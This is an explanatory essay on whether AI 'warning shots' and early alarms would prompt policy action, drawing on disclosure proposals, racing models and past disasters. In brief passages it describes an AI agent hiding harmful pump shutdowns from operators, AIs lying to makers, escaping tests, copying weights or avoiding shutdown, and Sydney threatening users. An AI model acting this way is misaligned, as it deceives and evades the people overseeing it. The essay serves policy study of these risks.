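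He was less right about embarrassment. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep calling such fears foolish until very near the end. But in 2021 Grace could cite a median estimate among machine-learning researchers of a 5% chance that AI would destroy the world or do something equally bad, and by 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI expected a joint slowdown. Worrying about AI became respectable gradually, much as she describes. People still disagree about what to do about it and how soon general AI will come.

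### Research productivity as an alarm

A useful alarm has to come early enough to leave time for a response and be clear enough that sceptics can't dismiss it. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said it is hard to find a measure that meets both conditions. Benchmark scores come early, but they rise steeply and level off near the maximum, and then a harder test replaces the old one. Even a perfect score on every benchmark in use at the time would not have convinced her that an AI could take over the world. High scores can also overstate how useful AI is. In a randomised trial by METR, software developers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, although Cotra didn't expect that result to last.

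She would instead sound the alarm when a company sees that it is making discoveries faster than before, which she calls "a very late but also very clear signal". To let outsiders notice it, she wants companies to disclose several things regularly:

- their highest internal benchmark scores, perhaps every three months, whether or not they release a product
- the share of changes to their code that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed
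- how much faster their staff think AI makes them, and the results of any internal trials

Regular dates matter because a company hiding its best model could still sell products slightly better than its rivals'. Cotra is particularly interested in code review because it shows how much authority people have handed over to AI. Requiring a person to approve every change limits how fast research can go.

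She would rather have companies tell the public than only a government office, partly because an alarm about an intelligence explosion would have to start a society-wide conversation. She compares this to the weeks of argument after Joe Biden's disastrous debate performance in 2024, which ended with his leaving the presidential race. She doubts that a small group of officials could have brought that about. She thinks it would be especially powerful for a well-known sceptic, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, to examine the data and change his mind. Rumours from parties in San Francisco can't persuade officials in Washington, London or Brussels, who need public evidence that nobody disputes.

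But this alarm comes late, and the public argument that follows takes more time. Suppose companies report every three months, the argument lasts one month, and a new law takes effect three months after it is signed, as California's SB 53 did. Up to seven months of a twelve-month window could then pass before any company had to obey the law, not counting the time legislators need to write it.

Anthropic has since published a measure close to what Cotra asked for. By its own index, its Claude models led less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because even if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people were no faster at the rest, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Under the same assumptions,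 AI would have to do half the work to double the pace.

The index could still be an early warning, but two readings are weak evidence of what comes next. Claude will lead about half of the research by February 2027 if the share rises by another 25 points in six months, but more than 90% if the share follows an S-curve through the same two readings towards 100%. A sceptic can also object that Anthropic decided what counts as leading and used its own models to rate the work.

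It may be hard to agree on when somebody has doubled the pace, even though that sounds like a clearer threshold. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was just under two, with an interval that extended well above and below that. The true figure could therefore already be past a doubling or still be some way short of it.

### A warning system borrowed from banking

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound and missed the risks building up across many banks. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) sees a similar gap in AI oversight and proposes a two-layer warning system, starting with the models that companies use internally.

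In the first layer, company staff, outside testers and government evaluators report dangerous capabilities, signs that a system is escaping control, security breaches and alignment faults. A government coordinator sorts the reports and passes them to expert groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group has agreed on its response in advance, such as cutting a system off from the network. This deals with diffusion of responsibility, because every report already has someone who must act on it. The coordinator can also see patterns that no single company can, such as the same trick for getting past safeguards working on two developers' models in the same period.

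The second layer sets how much testing, auditing and isolation a model needs. Models need more of these if they behave inconsistently under pressure or have had little expert testing, and an hour of testing counts for more when the tester is independent and has full access. They also need more if they could do widespread harm, which Mehta estimates as

ECAR = C × A × R

The name stands for "effective compute-at-risk". *C* is the effective computing power used in training, *A* is how independently the model can act, and *R* is how many users and other systems it can affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the industry's most autonomous model for *A* and its most widely used model for *R*.

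The part most like an alarm is a Capability Surge Index. It tracks how fast the combined ECAR of the most important developers is growing, their progress on tests of AI agents, and whether they have crossed danger thresholds they declared in advance. Bank regulators use the gap between lending and the size of the economy in a similar way. A high reading wouldn't tighten the rules automatically, but the coordinator would have to explain publicly what it had decided and why, which would at least make it harder to ignore a warning in private.

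The formula could miss what Cotra worries about most, a secret model that drives an intelligence explosion while only a company's own researchers use it. Such a model would have a tiny *R*, and so a low score. Mehta sets a minimum *R* for very capable models, but calls it small. Measuring autonomy against the leading model also hides progress that every company shares. If every model becomes twice as autonomous in a year, each company's *A* stays the same, because the model that defines 1 has improved too. The index would then depend on the agent tests and danger thresholds to show the change, and the tests level off like other benchmarks.

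Companies would also have reason to game the scores, so Mehta wants standard rules for setting them and outside audits. Mehta acknowledges a deeper objection, that the system could give false assurance, because its numbers are estimates built on other estimates and AI changes over weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. In response, Mehta proposes testing the system in exercises that simulate, for example, an insider stealing a model or several companies making a sudden advance together, and measuring how quickly people respond. The American agencies that would run the system can't require companies to report, so it would begin as a voluntary pilot.

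### Who has to believe the signal

Each of these signals only has to convince the people who could act on it, and those people doubt for different reasons.

| Signal | Who has to believe it | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Sceptical researchers whose opinions officials trust | AI has passed famous tests before without much changing |
| Share of research that AI leads | Rival developers and regulators | The company defines and rates the work itself |
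| Faster discoveries | Company leaders first, then governments | Leaders may fear helping competitors, and governments can't see the evidence |
| Capability Surge Index | The coordinator and the companies facing tighter rules | The scores are uncertain, and nobody has to comply |

The more people must agree to a response, the harder it is for a signal to trigger it. A handful of executives can pause a training run based on internal figures they all trust. A national law needs votes from legislators who have probably never seen those figures and will hear from lobbyists that the figures mean little. A deal like Plan A would also require Chinese officials to believe what American companies reported about their own research, and American officials to believe the Chinese figures.

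## What makes an event a warning shot, and would one change behaviour?

An accident might convince people who would never read a company's research figures. Some people in AI safety are counting on this. They expect smaller disasters to come before any catastrophe, and they expect governments to respond to them. But an event can frighten a whole country without leading to any useful action.

### Eight conditions for a useful warning

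People who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI have listed the conditions a warning shot would have to meet. It must be likely enough to happen at all, and early enough that a response can still prevent the catastrophe. It must make a strong impression and be sudden enough for people to share a moment of realisation. It must also be unexpected, because an event that everyone predicted changes nobody's mind. People must attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly, and it must cause a backlash against AI development rather than enthusiasm for it. Finally, somebody with influence must have a workable response ready.

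Suppose a water company lets an AI agent run its pumps in 2028 and tells it to cut energy costs. During a heatwave, the agent shuts down the pumps in three cities for two days, and 40 people die. Weeks later, investigators find that the agent had hidden the change from the operators.

| Condition | Does the event meet it? |
|---|---|
| Likely | Plausibly, if companies keep giving AI agents more authority |
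| Timely | Yes, if uncontrollable AI is still years away |
| Visceral | Yes: dry taps, evacuated hospitals and deaths |
| Sudden | Yes |
| Unexpected | Partly, since people already expect infrastructure to fail |
| Attributed to AI | Unclear, because the company blames a contractor until the logs come out |
| Backlash | No: people are angry with the water company, and AI firms offer better monitoring |
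| Response available | No: the only bill ready to pass requires backup pumps |

The deaths would lead the news for weeks, and the cities would probably get backup pumps, but nobody would limit the training of stronger AI.

A pandemic that somebody started with AI's help would be far more frightening, but it might be even harder to attribute to AI. The pathogen might not show that its maker used AI. The AI company might have deleted the relevant conversations or might prefer to hide them, and the maker could have spread the work over several accounts. Even if investigators proved the connection, governments might want more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack is easier to trace to AI, since an AI agent can work faster than any human hacker. But people have expected such attacks for years, and AI companies already argue that defenders need the same capabilities.

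The condition about backlash assumes that halting AI is the right response. Someone who thinks society can defend itself against AI might count vaccine stockpiles as a success. The other seven conditions are useful whichever policy people prefer.

### A convincing event may come too late

We could call a warning convincing only if it makes more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. When asked what would change their mind, one AI researcher said that an AI would have to take control of a data centre. By then it might be impossible to stop. People might also pass the point of no return without noticing, and carry on as normal for some time before the catastrophe.

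Weaker systems fail in ways that are easier to dismiss. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet (*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Around 2010, some people thought the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. Both have since happened in tests, and most people weren't concerned.

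The time between a convincing event and the point of no return also depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the gap is two years at today's pace. If progress becomes twice as fast, people have one year to respond, and if it becomes ten times as fast, they have about ten weeks. California's SB 53 took longer than that to come into force after the governor signed it. A warning shot is therefore much more useful before an intelligence explosion than during one.

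The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and others asked people who disagreed about AI what would change their estimates of the risk. The sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. They would raise it to 0.25% after a series of worsening accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, and to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Their estimates cover everything that happens afterwards, including how governments respond. A sceptic who expected a strong response would have less reason to raise the figure, so these small increases don't prove that sceptics would ignore the accidents.

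### How an accident could help

*Preparing for a warning shot* gives several reasons to expect failures before an AI takeover, whereas early arguments about AI risk often assumed that AI would seem safe until it suddenly took over. Developers frequently retrain and replace their models, so a misaligned model that expects to lose its goals might act before it is capable enough to succeed. Models are also much better at some things than others, so one that is very good at hacking might still overestimate its ability to stay hidden. And if progress is slow or uneven, there is more time for a recoverable failure to happen before an irreversible one.

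A visible failure also makes regulation politically easier. Governments are bad at regulating technical dangers that nobody has seen, but after an accident they only have to respond to something that has happened. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that much stronger action would need more evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might address it. An accident could provide that evidence and detail.

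A warning shot might not have to teach people anything new. As *Warning shots* notes, Americans knew about Soviet scientific advances before the satellite Sputnik, but its launch made them see what those advances meant. Many facts about AI risk are similarly public and have had little effect so far.

lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, predicts a strong reaction if an AI lab causes a major disaster. Another forum user offered to bet on it. If AI had unambiguously caused a disaster that killed at least a million people in or near the developed world, this user gave more than a 75% chance that nearly all dangerous AI work would stop for at least a month, and more than a 50% chance that it would stop for a year. That is a very high bar for a pause that might last only weeks.

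Engineers can also learn from accidents, which is how air-crash investigations make flying safer. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers can do this yet. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what caused it.

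### Why people may not see a warning

The essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, threatened some of its users. A few people saw an AI that its makers couldn't control, but others saw a bug, and many thought it was funny. A warning shot by definition does little harm, so it will often look clumsy or even endearing, like a small child threatening to kill someone. People can take a near miss as proof of danger or as proof that things turn out fine. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot hasn't committed to anything unless they say what would count as one.

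An if-then commitment avoids this circularity. A company could promise, for example, to stop training if a model copies its own weights out of the company's network. Safety researchers could also describe a planned demonstration to politicians or military officers and ask whether its success would convince them that something had to be done. The company or the officials could still back out, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but they would find it harder to claim that nothing important had happened.

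Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks most of a warning shot's effect depends on what people believe beforehand. She imagines an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it decides that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the true cause, much of the public would have lost interest or settled on another explanation. Some who accepted the truth might argue about whether doctors should have kept the patients alive at all.

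ChatGPT was an effective warning for Elmore. She already knew why many linguists thought a computer couldn't learn to talk that way, and what it would mean if one did. Within months she had left her job and started PauseAI US. Most people who saw the same program did not react this way, which is consistent with her argument. She therefore wants campaigners to teach a general picture of the danger instead of particular scenarios, since nobody can predict which accident will happen.

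This advice can be compatible with the condition that a warning be unexpected. People who understand the danger should be harder to surprise, but they can expect a kind of accident and still be shocked that it has come so soon. Elmore, for example, believed that machines might eventually talk, and ChatGPT changed her mind about when.

Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have the least incentive to report early signs, such as a model trying to escape during internal testing, so the public may never hear about them.

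### Soares's argument from the pandemic

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, doubts that governments would respond well even to a warning that everyone noticed. In early 2021 he advised effective altruists to treat the COVID-19 pandemic as practice for AI. He argued that if they couldn't persuade governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, they had no hope of getting countries to coordinate on AI. AI would be harder because it has enormous commercial interests behind it, whereas the virus research had only a few enthusiastic scientists. By the time he wrote the post, he thought effective altruists had achieved almost nothing.

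Soares considers two reasons for more hope. The first is that AI might need only modest help from governments, which he finds hard to believe. The second is that advisers who understand the danger might become more senior by the time it arrives. He has some sympathy for this idea but doubts that sensible advisers have much effect.

Several readers thought he was drawing too much from one case. One pointed out that governments had acted on other threats, such as the Y2K computer bug. He said their response depends on things like how suddenly the harm comes, whether it could affect decision-makers personally, and whether a policy is ready. Another, who had been in Britain during the pandemic, concluded that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. A third said it was too early to call the effort a failure, because campaigners normally expect a major reform to take 6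 to 10 years. That is a fair defence of the campaigners, but a reform that takes that long would come too late if transformative AI arrives within three years. AI companies might also slow down after a warning without waiting for governments.

A defender of Soares replied that his argument doesn't require governments to always fail. The defender argued that AI safety would require a government to do better than any government ever has, and that after the pandemic campaigners couldn't get even ordinary competence. On this view, people can keep trying to improve government but should prefer plans that don't depend on it.

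The pandemic also fails one of the eight conditions, since nobody has established that it began in a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even a small chance that such research had killed millions of people should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. That argument sensibly weighs the risks against the benefits, but a warning shot is supposed to move people who aren't moved by such calculations. The pandemic is therefore better evidence about how governments respond to a disaster with a disputed cause than about how they would respond to one that AI had clearly caused.

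Even after a warning shot, people could draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they had to build stronger systems for defence. Hasty rules might slow the most careful developers without affecting the reckless ones. People who become frightened in a day may still need years to learn enough about AI to choose a good policy. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if politicians who already wanted a ban took advantage of the disaster, much as American officials used the September 11 attacks to justify overthrowing Iraq's government.

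### A race in which disaster doesn't matter

These arguments mostly assume that people who took the danger seriously would slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which they wouldn't. Two countries, such as the United States and China, compete to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

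Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

Here *V* is the value of AGI, π the chance that it is aligned, and *S* the share of the value that the follower gets. *D* is what a disaster would cost each country, and *I* is what the leader spends. If the AGI is misaligned, both countries suffer the same disaster, so (1 − π) × *D* appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a country compares leading with following. It prefers to lead whenever

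V > I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

Tan expects the winner to take nearly everything, so *S* is close to zero. Suppose AGI is worth 30, has an 80% chance of being aligned and costs 10 to build, and the follower gets nothing. A warning shot then convinces both countries that each would lose 300 in a disaster instead of 100.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected payoff | −6 | −46 |
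| Follower's expected payoff | −20 | −60 |
| Advantage of leading | 14 | 14 |
| Value of AGI above which a country prefers to lead | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Value above which the leader expects to gain | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| Value above which the two countries together expect to gain | 62.5 | 162.5 |

Both countries expect to lose by deploying AGI, but each would lose more by letting the other go first, so a greater danger makes deployment a worse idea without making it less likely. Tan calls the range where countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It runs from 12.5 to 37.5 before the warning and from 12.5 to 87.5 afterwards.

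It can even speed up the race if each country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra advantage of

D × (π_self − π_rival)

where the two probabilities are a country's estimates for its own AGI and for its rival's. If they are 80% and 75%, this "saviour premium" is 5 before the warning and 15 after it. The value of AGI at which the country prefers to lead falls from 6.25 to below zero, so it would deploy first even if AGI were worthless, just to stop its rival from doing so. Both countries can believe this about each other, although they can't both be right.

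Tan concludes that a warning shot will help only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could make the leader deposit money before deployment and forfeit it for releasing an AGI without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's equations, a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin (2*D*, or 200 in the example before the warning) would stop the leader from deploying until the two countries together expected to gain. Tan admits that nobody could post that much, but any deposit helps. A deposit of 50 would raise the racing threshold from 12.5 to 25.

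The deposit could probably be much smaller than Tan calculates. Tan describes a deposit that the leader loses for any uncertified deployment, even if nothing goes wrong, but Tan's equation subtracts it only when the AGI is misaligned. If every uncertified deployment forfeits it, a deposit of 2 × (1 − π) × *D*, or 40 in the example, would be enough.

Governments could also agree to share the benefits. In the example, neither country would deploy too early if the follower were guaranteed 40% of AGI's value. After the warning, the share would have to be about 46%. But no authority can make the two countries pay deposits or share the benefits, so both solutions need an agreement between them.

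### Would the other side really go ahead?

The harm from a disaster cancels out of the model only because Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect the peace to continue. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, countries choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from going first. Tan answers that his own model describes a race already under way.

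The two cases can be combined by letting *q* be the chance that a country's restraint leads its rival to hold back too. If both hold back, suppose that neither gains or loses anything. With no share for the follower, a country then prefers to lead only if

V > (I + q × (1 − π) × D) / π

The harm from a disaster doesn't matter when *q* is zero, which is Tan's result, and matters fully when *q* is 100%. In the example, a country holds back before the warning only if it sees more than a 70% chance that its rival will do the same. After the warning, a chance of just over 23% is enough. So a warning shot can change behaviour even if it doesn't change the prize, as long as each side has some reason to think the other might hold back. Inspections and direct contact between governments could provide that reason.

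In the model, a warning also changes estimates of how bad a disaster would be, whereas an accident is more likely to change estimates of how probable one is. If an accident lowered both countries' estimate of π from 80% to 30%, the racing threshold would rise from 12.5 to about 33, and neither would want to lead for a prize of 30. The harm from a disaster would still cancel out, so they would stop because they no longer expected to win anything. A country that believed only its rival's AGI had become less safe would be in more of a hurry than before.

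Winning may also be worth less than Tan assumes. If the leading developers are about a month apart, as Cotra expects, a follower might deploy its own AGI before the leader could gain lasting control. The follower could then get a substantial share, so developers would have less reason to rush. Tan's assumption is more likely to hold if an intelligence explosion turns a one-month lead into an insurmountable one.

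Tan expects inspections to help most while both sides are far from AGI, because a country that can see its rival is years behind has time to be careful. When AGI is close, the slower country might learn from the same inspections that it is about to lose, and might rush out an unsafe system. A warning shot that leads to an agreement on inspections is therefore more useful early, unless the countries also agree to share the benefits.

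### Wait, prepare or assume that no warning will come?

Suppose campaigners want an international limit on AI, and there is a 30% chance that a useful warning comes while a limit could still help. They can wait for the warning, campaign as if it will never come, or spend much of their time preparing for it. The chances of success below are invented.

| Plan | Success without a warning | Success with a warning | Overall |
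|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 10% | 3% |
| Campaign as if no warning will come | 6% | 25% | 11.7% |
| Prepare for a warning | 3% | 40% | 14.1% |

Waiting is the worst option because a warning does little for people who have no draft law, no allies and no public that understands what it has seen. Preparing is better than campaigning if the chance of a useful warning is above about 17%. If the chance of such a warning is 10% a year, it takes nearly two years for the cumulative chance to reach that level. Someone who expects transformative AI within a year should therefore campaign now, while someone who expects it in 2035 should put more into preparation. The yearly chance may rise as companies give AI systems more authority, which would favour preparing sooner.

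The two plans overlap more than they appear to in the table. Elmore thinks campaigners should do the same persuasion work whether or not a warning comes. A reader of her essay replied that someone who expects sudden opportunities would also keep policy proposals ready and some resources in reserve. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends making predictions and commitments beforehand, because people will be panicking afterwards and may have strong incentives to interpret the event in their own favour.

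### Is it wrong to hope for a disaster?

Elmore has often heard people on her side say that they just have to hope for warning shots. She finds this callous, because the whole purpose of their work is to prevent disasters. One reader suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead, since politicians can become interested in AI without anyone getting hurt. ChatGPT created one such window.

People can prepare for an accident without wanting one, as hospitals do when they plan for train crashes. The harder case is a researcher who could prevent small accidents but worries that people would then never learn about the larger danger. One person who discussed this problem online was suspicious of any argument for allowing harm for the greater good. The argument for letting small accidents happen is weak even for people who judge actions only by their results. The victims' deaths would be certain,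 while the public might blame the wrong cause or demand more AI. And if people found out that safety researchers had let an accident happen, few would trust their next warning.

Researchers can get some of the same evidence without anyone being harmed. For example, they could train a model in a secure setting without one of its usual safety methods and see whether it tries to break into the company's servers. If it did, the developer would learn how much depended on that method. But outsiders can dismiss an experiment as contrived more easily than a real accident, and *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that researchers who fear AI may be tempted to exaggerate ambiguous results. Researchers could address both problems by publishing beforehand what they plan to test and which result would count as safe.

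## When have past disasters and near misses led to action?

No AI accident has yet killed thousands of people, so predictions about how governments would respond to one are based on their responses to other dangers, usually reactor accidents, pollution and epidemics. Countries signed a treaty within months of some of these but did little after others except pay for the damage.

### How a policy window opens

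In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments neglect a problem for years and then suddenly pass a large reform. He described three streams that develop mostly independently. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, often without a crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and the demands of interest groups. A policy window is a short period when a problem has people's attention, a workable solution exists, and politicians have the motive and the power to adopt it.

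Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that a solution has to exist before a problem gets attention, because attention often moves elsewhere before anyone could design one from scratch. Developing a solution usually takes years. Specialists circulate an idea, others object, and the idea changes until it looks feasible, affordable and acceptable to the public and to elected politicians. Somebody then has to connect it to the problem of the moment. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs and wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Even so, most windows of opportunity close before anyone has used them.

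Having a solution ready makes action more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials pay attention to a problem 20% of the time, a workable solution exists 20% of the time, and politicians are willing to act 20% of the time. If the three are independent, they coincide 0.8% of the time. If a solution is always ready, that rises to 4%. The real gain could be larger, because officials sometimes pay lasting attention to a problem only when they know something can be done about it.

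Kingdon's theory is much easier to apply afterwards than beforehand. A scholar can say that the streams met if a reform passes, or that one of them was missing if it fails. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found that only 334 of the 3,459 articles that cited the framework from 2014 to 2022 applied it. An earlier review had complained that researchers used the same terms with different meanings. The three streams are probably best treated as a checklist for people preparing a reform, since they can't be used to predict when one will pass.

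### Which disasters change policy

Kingdon said that a problem often needs a push from a "focusing event", such as a crisis. Thomas Birkland, who studies policy after disasters, defined the term more precisely as a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm or reveals a possible future harm. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. He calls these *potential* focusing events, because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get.

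The number of victims is a poor guide. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a study that Birkland co-wrote, compared outbreaks of new diseases between 1995 and 2020 with the number of times they came up in the United States Congress. Eight extra cases of avian flu worldwide in a three-month period went with about a third more entries in the official record. For COVID-19, 1.7 million extra cases went with roughly twice as many. (The paper gives this as a 70% increase, but a coefficient of 0.706 in this type of model means a doubling.)

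Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate their field, but far fewer change the law. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, because each side promotes its own account of the problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 did lead to new law, ending a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland looks for four conditions for policy change: media attention, concern among a large part of the public, groups that campaign on the issue, and policy ideas that already exist. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event is usually not enough. Opportunities for policy change arise more often after several events have revealed the same failure, including events in neighbouring places.

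When governments do act, they may choose the wrong remedy. After a flood or an earthquake, American politicians mostly pay for relief and rebuilding. Rebuilding is the best time to strengthen houses or move them off a floodplain, but Birkland found that people lose interest in prevention once rebuilding has started. The main federal grant programme for prevention paid out only after a disaster. From 1988 to mid-1996, it spent less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief, although a later study estimated that each dollar spent on prevention brought four dollars in benefits.

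Political support for prevention can be weak, as it was for Project Impact, a federal programme that helped towns prepare for disasters. In 2001 an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, and did relatively little damage in Seattle, which was in the programme. Supporters credited the preparations. The Bush administration ended the programme that year, calling it ineffective, and few local officials fought for it. Prevention earns less credit than relief because people can't identify the houses that would have fallen down without it.

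### Five cases compared

The comparison below concerns action between countries, which is what many campaigners want for AI.

| Event | Already in place | International response | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A national regulator; voluntary international standards | No treaty | – |
| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | A hypothesis from 1974, a framework treaty, and substitutes in development | The Montreal Protocol, with binding limits | 28 months |
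| Chernobyl, 1986 | An international agency with voluntary guidelines | Two binding conventions | 5 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | The same agency and the conventions | A non-binding action plan | 6 months |
| COVID-19, from late 2019 | The World Health Organization and binding health regulations | Revised regulations, then a pandemic agreement | About 4½ years for the first and 5½ for the second |

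### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault, made worse by mechanical failures and operators' mistakes, melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes, frightened partly by contradictory official statements and perhaps by *The China Syndrome*, a film released 12 days earlier about a similar accident. A presidential commission reported that autumn, and the national regulator changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning. In December the nuclear industry founded its own institute to inspect plants and compare their performance.

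Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own reactors, but nobody negotiated a treaty. The harm had stayed in one country, and the United States could correct the failures alone. The reforms were meant to prevent the next accident, and the industry institute was running within nine months, so a study that counted only treaties would wrongly record this as an ignored warning. The institute later served as the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators, founded after Chernobyl.

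The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. Workers at a Swedish power station detected it two days later, before the Soviet Union had admitted to an accident. No general treaty obliged a country to warn its neighbours, and the accident made this gap obvious. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was well placed to fill it because the Soviet Union was already a member, both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts, and in 1984 and 1985 the agency had published voluntary guidelines on emergency help and on warning about releases that cross borders. In September 1986 countries adopted a convention on each subject.

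Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree on who should hold the talks. The treaty banning landmines took 14 months, which was unusually fast, and the Law of the Sea convention took nine years. Those treaties were more ambitious, though, so they give only a rough idea of how long nuclear talks would have taken in a new forum.

The modest content of the two conventions also helped governments agree quickly. Both deal with what countries do after an accident. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power stations themselves until 1994, eight years after the explosion. As with floods, they agreed on how to respond to a disaster much sooner than on how to prevent one.

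After Fukushima, a severe accident and an existing international agency were not enough to produce new binding rules. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, 7 on the international scale, its cause was clear, and the IAEA had 25 more years of experience, but the result was a voluntary action plan. This may be partly because Fukushima released far less radioactive material, and much of it drifted over the Pacific. The two accidents share a rating because 7 is the highest, so it covers accidents of very different sizes. The conventions from 1986 and 1994 also left less for a new treaty to do. Still, Switzerland proposed making stricter design rules binding, and in 2015 the other parties would agree only to a declaration.

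Some national responses were much stronger. Within about three months of the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations by 2022. It had passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had extended the stations' lifetimes only in 2010, so the politicians who wanted them closed had a policy ready and a large movement behind them. Germany had suffered no harm from the accident, and this existing policy and support mattered more than how close the country was to the damage.

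### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for about ten years. In March 1985 countries signed a framework convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which did set limits, followed in September 1987.

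Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had a framework and a timetable before they heard of the ozone hole, and they signed the protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's influence on the talks for that reason. The dates don't clearly favor the common account, in which an alarming discovery led to a treaty. The discovery certainly increased public concern, but nobody can say whether the protocol would have failed without it.

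Commercial interests had also changed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, backed international limits in 1986. It was developing substitutes, and rules that applied to every producer would create a market for them. Ronald Reagan's administration, which generally disliked regulation, then pushed for a strong treaty, partly because Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing.

The first version of the protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required a complete phase-out and added a fund for poorer countries. The world has since cut its use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98% from the 1990 level. Starting with a weak limit that was easy to strengthen let governments act before the evidence was complete, but it still took 13 years to get from the hypothesis to the protocol.

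### COVID-19

The Covid-19 pandemic killed millions of people but fits Birkland's definition poorly. DeLeo and colleagues point out that it spread worldwide, built up over weeks, and was known to health officials before most of the public had heard of it. It still dominated politics, and between March and August 2020 the United States Congress passed 11 laws in response, one of them worth $2 trillion.

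All of them dealt with the emergency, for example through loans, sick pay and testing, and none tried to prevent another pandemic. The lessons Congress did learn were about details. For example, legislators relaxed the conditions on loans after small businesses complained. The study stops in 2020, in the middle of the crisis, so it couldn't have found slower reforms.

Those came through the World Health Organization (WHO), and they built on earlier scares. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had led to stronger International Health Regulations in 2005, while the Ebola epidemic of 2014 produced many calls for better preparation but no treaty. Countries revised the regulations again in 2024, and in May 2025 they adopted a pandemic agreement after more than three years of talks. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement. Countries left the hardest question, how to share dangerous pathogens and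 the vaccines made from them, to an annex. They must adopt that annex before anyone can sign the agreement, which then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States, previously the WHO's largest funder, took no part in the final agreement, and its withdrawal from the organisation took effect in January 2026.

In 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories, the government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, even though nobody had died. Scientists had been arguing about such experiments for three years by then, so officials knew what a pause might look like. In 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

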